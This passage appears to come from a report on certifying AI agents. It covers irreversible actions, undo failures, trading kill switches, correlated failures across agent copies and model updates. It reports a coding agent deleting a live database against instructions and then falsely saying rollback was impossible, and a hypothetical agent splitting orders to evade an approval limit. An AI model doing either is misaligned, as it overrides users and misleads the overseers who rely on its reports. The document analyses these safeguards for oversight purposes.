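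Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a long task can easily include one. If irreversible calls occurred at random, about 55% of 100-call tasks would include at least one, though in practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where most steps read or edit files, so agents in sales or customer service may well have a higher share. Claude's ratings did not separate real actions from simulated ones, and the figure counts a misdirected payment the same as a wrong meeting time.

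The meaning of "irreversible" varies between schemes. Waghmare and Sufi put an email to an outsider in R4, while Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A certificate that allowed an agent to take "compensable actions" on its own would permit such an email under the second scheme but not the first.

### When undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works, using small files, databases and browser pages on their own computers. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then added a separate paragraph, and they tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved original also erased the colleague's paragraph in all four variants. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped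 and left the decision to a human.

Other undo commands failed in similar ways. In Git, the version-control system most programmers use, the documented undo steps back by one saved change. If a colleague had saved a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change from the history and kept the agent's. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the starting state but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox could recover an unsent draft from a plain text box, but Safari could not. All three browsers lost drafts written in a rich-text editor.

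Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific claims, so the results can't be used to estimate how often recovery fails in real companies. They do show that an undo command is not enough to make an action reversible, and that an action can become less reversible over time as other people build on the change. If an agent makes an R1 change on Friday evening and nobody reviews it until Monday, the change may no longer be R1 by then.

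One well-known deletion turned out to be reversible. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had instructed the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The agent replied to him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The public account comes mainly from posts by the two men, not from an independent investigation.

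The agent misjudged whether its action could be reversed, so a safeguard that relied on its judgment would have failed too. Replit's remedy of separating the development and production databases does not require a better model, because the same command run during development would destroy only test data.

### Ten seconds of reaction time

A Level 3 driver has ten seconds to take over, and in that time a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 300 metres. In the same time, an agent that makes 20 calls a second completes 200 actions, and at Anthropic's rate one or two of them would be irreversible. A single language model often needs a second or more per call, so 20 a second is fast for one model, but one command can start a script that sends thousands of emails.

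However, an agent is easier to pause or slow down than a car. A car cannot simply halt in its lane when it needs help, and braking from 30 metres per second at a firm 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres. An agent has no momentum, so its harness can hold a call for a minute or a week, often with no harm except the delay. The harness can also cap the rate. A limit of one call a second would reduce 200 actions in ten seconds to 10, whereas a car at a twentieth of normal motorway speed would be a hazard. An agent can therefore act faster than its supervisor can follow only if the harness does not make it wait.

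Waiting for approval makes the agent less useful. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs through their gate, which requires approval for actions rated R2 or higher and adds checks on outgoing data. It would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Requiring approval before any change would have led to 1,895 requests, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce interruptions.

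Blocking actions that are hard to undo can stop an agent from completing its tasks. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that blocks a call unless the gate finds a good enough way to undo it. The tests used six models in simulated airline, retail and telecoms customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service, mostly for weaker models. In retail, the score of a stronger model, Qwen3.5 (27B), fell from 0.383 to 0.173, possibly because customers often want something that is hard to undo. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

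### Stopping halfway through a chain of transactions

A self-driving car can pull over regardless of the trip's purpose, but stopping an agent partway through a task may leave things worse than letting it finish. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and is about to buy a conference ticket when its user presses stop. The user now has travel bookings but no ticket. If the harness cuts the connection after sending the payment request but before receiving a reply, nobody knows whether the payment went through, and a second attempt might pay twice. A safe stop therefore requires finding out the result of the last call, then either completing the sequence of actions or undoing it.

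Database engineers can undo a partly completed transaction with the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. They split a long transaction into steps T1 to Tn and pair each step with a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If the transaction stops after step k, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Ck back to C1. Suppose cancelling the flight costs €60, cancelling the hotel is free, and the €300 ticket is non-refundable. An agent that books the flight and then the hotel before stopping can cancel both, and the user loses €60. If it had bought the ticket first, stopping at any later point would cost the user at least €300, so agents should take irreversible steps last.

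Compensating for an action may not restore the original situation, since a user who tries to rebook a flight may find it full or more expensive. Zhai and colleagues also argue that a better model cannot reduce these losses once the agent has acted, and that only different tools or a different order of steps can.

Kang and colleagues describe two systems that adapt the pattern for agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it sets up a workflow and runs them in reverse after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse. Zhai and colleagues tested a related method on simulated jobs, such as planning an event, in which the user changed the request midway. Their agent undid its work only back to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request. In 1,008 runs, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of starting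 over, and it wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. But every simulated tool came with a correct label for its reversibility, which real tools often lack. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, calls rollback the rarest capability.

A certifier can test a car's emergency stop as one manoeuvre in many situations. For a booking agent with three tools, the certifier can list the possible chains of actions and test a stop at each point. A general-purpose agent assembles a new chain for each request, so each tool would have to declare a compensating action, and the agent's harness would have to record one after every step. This takes a lot of work but is feasible for R1 and R2 steps. An R4 step has no compensating action, so the only protection is a check before it happens.

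### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

An error in ordinary trading software led Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, to take on positions in 45 minutes that cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once made the function stop when the customer's order was filled, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not retest the function. In July 2012 staff installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened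 on 1 August, the old code on that server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders the router produced over four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the open, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alarms, and they had no guidance on when to disconnect the router. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there as well. Knight came close to bankruptcy and paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times'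 *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

The router had one specified function and contained no AI, so speed is a problem for automation in general. The SEC wrote that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected that limit to the router. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

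### Limits in place of levels

Knight broke a rule that was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to block orders that appear erroneous or exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The thresholds must apply to each customer and to the firm as a whole, and the broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the failure. Its wording was defective, but the underlying review was more seriously flawed because it listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they worked without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A certificate for an agent could fail in the same way if assessors test the agent's approval steps and sandbox without checking which failures these controls would miss.

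European rules also rely on limits and hardly grade the software by autonomy. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can count as algorithmic if a computer determines any aspect of an order other than its routing or post-trade processing. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has clarified that this holds even where humans intervene. The human's role matters mainly for one exemption. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), software that only makes investment decisions is exempt from the testing requirements if people carry out its orders by non-automated means.

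For other trading software, the firm must set limits before deployment on the number of financial instruments and trading venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. A designated person must authorise each deployment and each substantial update. The firm must also have a "kill functionality". The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), defines this as the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. It does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned the shares if it had used one after 45 minutes.

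Most of these controls have an equivalent in an agent's harness:

| Trading control | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Limits on the value and number of orders | Limits on payments, deletions and messages, per task and per day |
| Kill function for unexecuted orders | A queue that delays outgoing actions, so that a stop can still cancel them |
| A record of which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order | A log that links each action to an agent, its version and its user |

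A third party could test all three, as it could a sandbox, whatever the agent's task. But trading limits work well partly because every order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can add up its exposure in dollars and stop at a threshold. An agent's payments can be added up the same way, but its disclosures can't, because a single email with the customer database attached would stay within any limit on the number of messages. For actions like that, a certifier would have to require approval every time or certify the agent only without the tool that performs them.

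## Many copies of one agent acting at once

If a harness lets an agent pay out at most €500 a day, a company that runs 1,000 copies of the agent can still lose €500,000 in a day. A cap shared by all the copies would solve that. A harder problem is that the copies run the same model with the same prompts and tools, so a situation that makes one of them fail may make all of them fail at the same time. Human clerks rarely all make the same mistake at once. But a robotaxi fleet also runs one software version, so the problem may not be specific to agents.

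### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

A common-cause failure happens when several units fail together because they share a fault. Engineers often install a spare unit in case the first one fails, but the spare is useless if both fail for the same reason.

Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, split the shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why a unit failed, and the coupling factor explains why the others failed with it. For example, two pressure sensors may both give wrong readings because a technician calibrated them badly (the root cause) and used the same procedure on each (the coupling factor). Typical coupling factors in the slides include the same design, software, staff, procedures and environment, all of which copies of an agent can share. A cascade, in which one unit's failure overloads the next, usually doesn't count as a common-cause failure.

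Functional safety engineers, who work on protective equipment such as shutdown valves, usually measure the problem with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a unit's failures that come from a common cause. If a unit fails at rate λ, its independent failures occur at rate (1 − β)λ and its common-cause failures at rate βλ.

Suppose a valve fails to close one time in 1,000, and an engineer adds a second valve behind it. If the valves fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If β, the share of a valve's failures that come from a common cause, is 10%, a common cause disables both one time in 10,000, 100 times as often. A third valve would barely help, because in the simplest version of the model a common cause disables every unit.

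Engineers have tended to underestimate β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests values from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, whereas a 2013 handbook had used 5% to 7%. The installations also differed greatly, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment. β depends partly on how each site installs and maintains its equipment, so a manufacturer can't simply state it for a product.

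### A thousand copies with the same failure rate

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each do one task a day, and each copy has a 0.001 probability of failing. The expected number of failures is one a day, whether or not the copies fail together. But the chance of a very bad day changes enormously:

| How the copies fail | Chance of a day without failures | Chance of ten or more failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
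|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37% | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| With β = 10% | 41% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always together | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A certificate that states only a failure rate per copy would be correct in all three rows. That would be enough for some kinds of harm. If each failure costs €20 and has no other effect, the company loses an average of €20 a day in every case. The difference between the rows matters when failures make one another worse or when people have to repair them. A support team that can repair ten failures a day would cope on practically every day if the copies failed independently. If they always failed together, the team would wait nearly three years on average, then face 1,000 failures in one day.

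Correlation also makes test results weaker than they look. The 3/F rule assumes independent trials, so if a tester gives the same three tasks to 1,000 copies and the copies behave alike, the result is closer to three trials than to 3,000. To show that the whole group fails together at most once in 10,000 days, a certifier would need 30,000 simulated days of the group's work without such a failure.

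Identical copies do help certification, since test results apply only to matching units, but that same similarity is a coupling factor.

### One fault in 950 cars

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, and then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, which dragged the pedestrian forward. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a problem, so the fault was in the part of the system meant to limit harm.

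Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report*, dated 2 November 2023, listed 950 affected driving systems, all with the defect. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, dates the recall 7 November. One software update could correct the fault in every car. An earlier fault had also come from a single release, in January 2023. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, that software could mispredict how articulated vehicles would move, and Cruise fixed the problem in March by updating all affected cars.

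All 950 systems had the defect, but they would not have failed together, because a shared fault causes a mass failure only if its trigger reaches many units at about the same time. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, that would have been once every three and a half months to three years across the fleet. The fault appeared only in rare circumstances, such as when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path after a collision, and two cars would hardly ever have met such circumstances on the same day.

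### Robotaxis that stopped together

Such a trigger affected Waymo's fleet on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer.

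According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, one at the substation. The 1,500 figure is uncertain because Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo operated "hundreds" of robotaxis in the city and that the number on the road that day was unclear.

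This could have happened without any fault in the cars' software. Suppose 20 remote workers each handle one request a minute, and 1,000 cars each send one request an hour. The workers can handle the roughly 17 requests that arrive each minute. If a blackout makes each car send a request every 20 minutes, 50 arrive each minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. Testing one car would not reveal this backlog, because a single car gets a quick answer. The J3016 level doesn't reveal it either, since a Level 4 car that receives remote advice is still Level 4. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars.

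In Wuhan, the problem seems to have been in the company's own system, though little more has been explained publicly. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. One passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered the safety stops and that Wuhan has over 1,000 of these cars, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped.

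Stopping is usually an acceptable response to a fault in one car, but a hundred cars that stop at the same time block roads and need more rescuers than the company has on duty. Vehicle fleets therefore also have common-cause failures, which a certificate for a single vehicle does not cover.

### Why copies of an agent are still different

A robotaxi company has to buy or build every car, so its fleet grows slowly enough for city officials to notice. An agent's user can start another copy in seconds at little cost, and an agent with the right tools can start copies itself. In September 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were running on Anthropic's main internal platform, more than 30 times the number of systems in Cruise's recall. If all copies share a fault, the largest possible failure grows with the number of copies, while the failure rate per copy stays the same. A certificate could set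 a maximum number of copies, and the harness could enforce it, but somebody would have to count copies across all harnesses that use the same model.

Copies of an agent are also more likely than cars in a fleet to encounter the same trigger for an error at the same time. Cars drive on different streets in different traffic, but a company may assign 1,000 copies of an agent to the same kind of document. If a large supplier changes its invoice template overnight, all the copies encounter the new format the next morning. They work quickly, so they may finish a day's work before anyone checks the first result. The company can reduce this risk by starting with ten copies and adding the rest after a review.

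Recovery can be easier than with cars, because paused agents don't block a road and nobody has to retrieve them. But every copy can be paused at once only if they are all under common control.

The last two differences affect safety most directly. Agents can exchange messages and divide work, whereas cars in a fleet affect one another mainly through traffic and shared services. Companies also use agents to check other agents, and whether this works depends on how similar the agents' errors are.

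### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They compared this rate with the rate expected if both models picked among the wrong answers at random.

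| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often, but using different suppliers did not reliably solve the problem. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures, so better models may be worse at catching one another's mistakes.

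Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since two unrelated models may both choose a wrong answer that is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this with 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. They scored the pair's shared errors on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means the maximum possible.

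They also estimated how differently the models generate text by measuring how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers when it processed them together. The most similar pairs had an average error score of 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086, so choosing models that write differently was associated with about half as much excess correlation, though some remained. How much the answers differed in meaning hardly mattered by itself. The study shows an association within this group of models and does not prove that greater diversity reduces shared errors.

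Shared errors also limit how much voting can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared the majority answer of 15 models with the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on about 99.6% of questions.

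Shared errors can make checking much less effective. Suppose an agent codes 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, and a second model codes every invoice again. An error goes undetected if the second model makes the same mistake. If the second model independently fails on 10% of invoices and chooses at random among three wrong codes, it misses about three errors. If it fails on half of the invoices that the first agent got wrong, and chooses the same wrong code 60% of the time, it misses 30. These numbers are invented, except for the 60%, which comes from Helm. A second copy of the first agent's model would probably miss even more.

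A checker also cannot rely on the models' confidence to find the errors they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were confident in many of the wrong answers they shared. However, the test had only 46 questions and gave weak evidence that the models shared more errors than expected by chance.

A certifier who uses a language model to grade tests could report a failure rate that is too low. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Some of the grading therefore has to rest on answers that people have verified.

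All these studies tested models on questions, mostly multiple choice, not agents that use tools. An agent's errors also depend on its harness and on what it has read, and Tieman and Markou would include both in any comparison of agents. Different information can therefore help a checker, in line with Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for guards. For example, a program that looks up the payment in the bank's records may catch an error that another copy of the agent would repeat.

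### Why one agent's certificate says little about a group

Even if the agents' errors were independent, a group could still fail because of how its members interact. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) conclude that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider only agents that a single organisation configures and controls, which should be the easiest case.

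Their term for the common-cause problem is monoculture collapse. In one of their examples, five agents in a fraud detection system have separate jobs but are variants of the same base model. Fraudsters find a wording that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence that the payments are legitimate. Using different models would help if their errors differed.

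Using different models would not necessarily prevent conformity bias, in which agents influence one another while they work. If one agent makes a confident mistake and a second accepts it, a third sees two agents in agreement, and the group can end up more confident than any agent was at first. This can happen even in a vote if the agents see how the others have voted, so a harness should collect all the votes before revealing any.

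Cascades don't require a shared fault either. In another example, one agent misreads the number format in an order, and the agents after it buy materials, reorganise the factory schedule and book trucks for the wrong quantity. Each of these later agents does its job properly with the information it received. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions to goods it doesn't need.

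Limits on each agent can also fail when two agents pursue different goals. Reid and colleagues describe a stock agent that must keep products available and a finance agent that must keep little money tied up in stock. The finance agent requires the chief financial officer's approval for orders over $10,000, so the stock agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. An assessor who tested the approval rule with one agent and one order would find that it worked. The example is hypothetical, so it shows how such failures could happen but not how often they do.

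A group also has too many combinations for a certifier to test them all. A group of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, not counting larger subgroups or the order in which messages arrive. A certifier could reduce the number by treating the group as one system with a fixed design. The certificate would then name the maximum number of agents, the channels they may use to exchange messages, the limits they share, and how many requests for help the human staff can handle. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the group's exposure to real consequences. An airport shuttle operator could similarly add cars to a route a few at a time.

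In a later report, published in 2026, Reid and colleagues explain where this approach stops working. They distinguish three tiers of governance. In the first, one organisation controls every agent and could submit the whole group for certification. In the second, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules. An assessor could check each agent against those rules, but no single organisation could change the whole system if the agents' interactions caused harm. In the third, agents meet on the open internet without a central authority. A certifier then has no fixed group to test, because anyone can add agents at any time.

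## Model updates and the identity of the certified system

Even a company that controls all its agents may not know whether today's agent is the one a certifier tested last month. A certificate applies to a named system, so someone has to track what that name covers. For a car, it covers a vehicle type and its approved software, and one manufacturer is responsible for both. But several companies can each change part of an agent without telling the others.

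### The parts of an agent that can change

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists the parts of an agent that may change while it is in use, including its model, prompt, tools, memory, learned skills and harness. The table below groups these parts and adds the servers that run the model and the material the agent reads, which are outside the agent but also affect its behaviour.

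| Part | Who usually changes it | What a certificate could name |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's provider | A dated version, if the provider offers one |
| Servers that run the model | The provider or a cloud company | Usually nothing, because customers cannot see them |
| System prompt and other harness code | The company that builds the agent | The exact text and code |
| Tools | The builder, or the outside companies that run them | The builder's own tools; others only if their owners publish versions |
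| Memory | The agent, as it works | A copy that is out of date after the next session |
| Permissions | The user or the user's employer | A permitted range, if the harness enforces it |
| Websites and documents | Anyone | Nothing fixed |

Suppose the provider replaces the model every 60 days, the builder updates the harness every week, and one of the tools changes every 30 days. The system would then change about 0.19 times a day (1/60 + 1/7 + 1/30), so the exact configuration that a certifier tested would last about five days on average. Under the renewal rule that Feng and colleagues propose for autonomy certificates, any of these changes could end the certificate.

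An agent can also become unsuitable without any of its parts changing. In Shajari's example, a company tests a trading agent on the assumption that markets are reasonably calm, and then a severe disruption hits. The test results are still genuine but no longer apply. Shajari concludes that an agent should not keep its authority to act merely because it has the same name and login.

Regulators of cars, medical devices and AI systems have each found a way to separate changes that need a new approval from those that do not. Without this distinction, a certificate would either end with every change, which would make it useless, or ignore all changes, which would make it misleading.

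### Updating an approved car

*UN Regulation No 156*, from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts international rule-making on vehicles, sets the rules for updating a car's software after the car has been approved. It took effect on 22 January 2021. An authority approves the manufacturer's process for handling updates before it approves the vehicle type. In the Netherlands, the approval authority is RDW. According to its *Software updates*, RDW or a technical service audits the process, and RDW then issues a certificate for at most three years, which it can withdraw early.

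The manufacturer also gives an identifier, called an RXSWIN, to the software relevant to a particular approval. The "X" stands for the number of the regulation, such as 157 for automated lane keeping. UN Regulation 156 requires a register of all the software versions covered by each identifier, with data that reveals any alteration. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port.

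Before each update, the manufacturer has to check and record three things:

- whether the update changes any parameter that the authority used to approve a system
- whether it adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or switched off at approval
- whether the earlier test results still cover the car

If the update requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also change the identifier. After a smaller update the identifier stays the same, so it identifies an approved state that several software versions can share. Changing configuration parameters also counts as an update, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the check by activating code already in the car. Before installation, the manufacturer must also be able to tell the user what the update is for and which functions it changes.

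The manufacturer does the sorting, and the authority relies mainly on its audit of the process and its right to inspect the records. In May 2026, the working group was still discussing how to number approvals when software changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. A proposal from the same month would add software identification to 13 regulations, including those on braking and steering. According to a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended regulation requires a manufacturer that updates cars already on the road to have an identifier for every approval it assesses in the process.

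### Approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a change to a medical device before the manufacturer has made it. Conventional approval assumes that a device stays as it was, as *Predetermined Change Control Plans* explains, and this suits machine learning badly because manufacturers improve such software by retraining it. A manufacturer may therefore submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

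1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes and the performance that the changed device should reach.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version and has the same three parts.

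The manufacturer can release a change without a new submission if the plan lists it and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. If the plan lists the change but the new version misses a pass mark, a new submission is likely to be necessary. An unlisted change requires a submission under the ordinary rules if it affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks having the device seized.

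The FDA cites the plan's version number in its letter of authorisation, so the authorisation covers a device together with a specific version of the permitted changes. The FDA will also consider plans that let software install changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a real update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of other patients that it correctly clears). The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data, and checked that it was no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. Such plans are still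 fairly rare. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one.

The same approach could work for the agent that only matches invoices. Its plan might allow the firm to move to the provider's next model if the new version wrongly matches at most one in 1,000 bad invoices. The firm can set that pass mark because it knows what the agent is for and which failure is worst. But the FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. The builder of a general-purpose agent could not describe a new model that way, because the model affects everything the agent does, including tasks that nobody has requested yet.

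### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system is on the market, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The high-risk duties do not apply yet.

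A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning a change in advance, much as a device manufacturer can with an FDA plan. But for most high-risk uses the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to agree that the planned changes are safe. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties.

The rules for general-purpose models define identity more loosely. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission considers a model to be the same one after further training by its provider, as long as that training builds on the same large initial training run. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but the model can behave quite differently after such training and still legally be the same model.

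The table compares the three schemes using an agent that ranks job applicants, which the AI Act treats as high-risk. Only the Act would cover this agent, so the other two columns apply their schemes' rules by analogy.

| Change | UN Regulation 156 | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | New approval unless the old test results still hold, which is hard to show | No new approval if the plan lists the change and the agent passes the tests | No new assessment if the builder planned for it; otherwise it depends on the effect |
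| The builder adds a line to the prompt about career breaks | A recorded check, and new approval if the tests no longer cover the agent | Same as above | Same as above |
| The builder lets the agent send rejections itself | New approval, because this is a new function | Probably a new submission, because the intended use changes | Probably a new assessment, because the intended purpose changes |

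Letting the agent send rejections raises its autonomy and is the easiest change to classify. Replacing the model is harder to classify, even though the agent's autonomy level and list of functions stay the same. Under the Act, the builder may not even know that the model has been replaced. The builder and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs, and the builder could use that agreement to require notice of changes.

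### Release pace and approval time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, 169 days later, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days after that. It also released Opus 4.7 and 4.8 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, so a customer who took every release changed models more often than these dates suggest.

Approvals have taken longer. Mercedes-Benz received approval for Drive Pilot more than ten months after UN Regulation No. 157 came into force, though the company could have begun preparing earlier and the review itself may have taken much less time. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Collins Aerospace worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration for over a year on a small machine-learning component that calculates an aircraft's best cruising altitude. Collins chose a function that aircraft already had to try out the certification process, so later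 components may go through faster.

If a new model comes out every *G* days and its review takes *R* days, the certified version is the newest one for *G* − *R* days. When models come out every 60 days, a 45-day review leaves 15 days. A one-year review would end after about six newer models had come out.

Customers don't have to use the newest model, so the problem is smaller than this comparison suggests. If a provider keeps a version available for a year, a 60-day review leaves 305 days of certified use. Aviation accepts this kind of delay. On the panel that Evans reports on, Kyle Ford of Collins said that engineers freeze a model once they have verified it, which gives "same input, same output every time". Aviation has not solved safe updating either. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation called it "the next big question" and hoped that regulators would eventually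 allow periodic updates without full recertification.

UN Regulation 156's approach is much faster because the authority certifies the update process. At one release every 60 days, a three-year process certificate would span about 18 models. But the manufacturer would still have to decide for each model whether the old test results hold.

### Different behaviour under the same name

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that kept the model's name but made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, the results of its automated evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead. It first reduced the problem by changing the system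 prompt, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

OpenAI meant to change its model in April, even if it did not foresee the effect, but later that year Anthropic changed its models' behaviour by accident. In September 2025 it explained that three server faults had intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another fault made the model occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The models themselves had not changed, so a certificate naming the exact model version would have remained accurate while the agent got worse.

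In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code's harness by making an automated check the default. Users who had never touched that setting went from approving each action to approving few of them, while the product name stayed the same. An autonomy-level certificate that did not name the approval setting would then have described the wrong level for those users.

### Pinned versions, notices and re-testing

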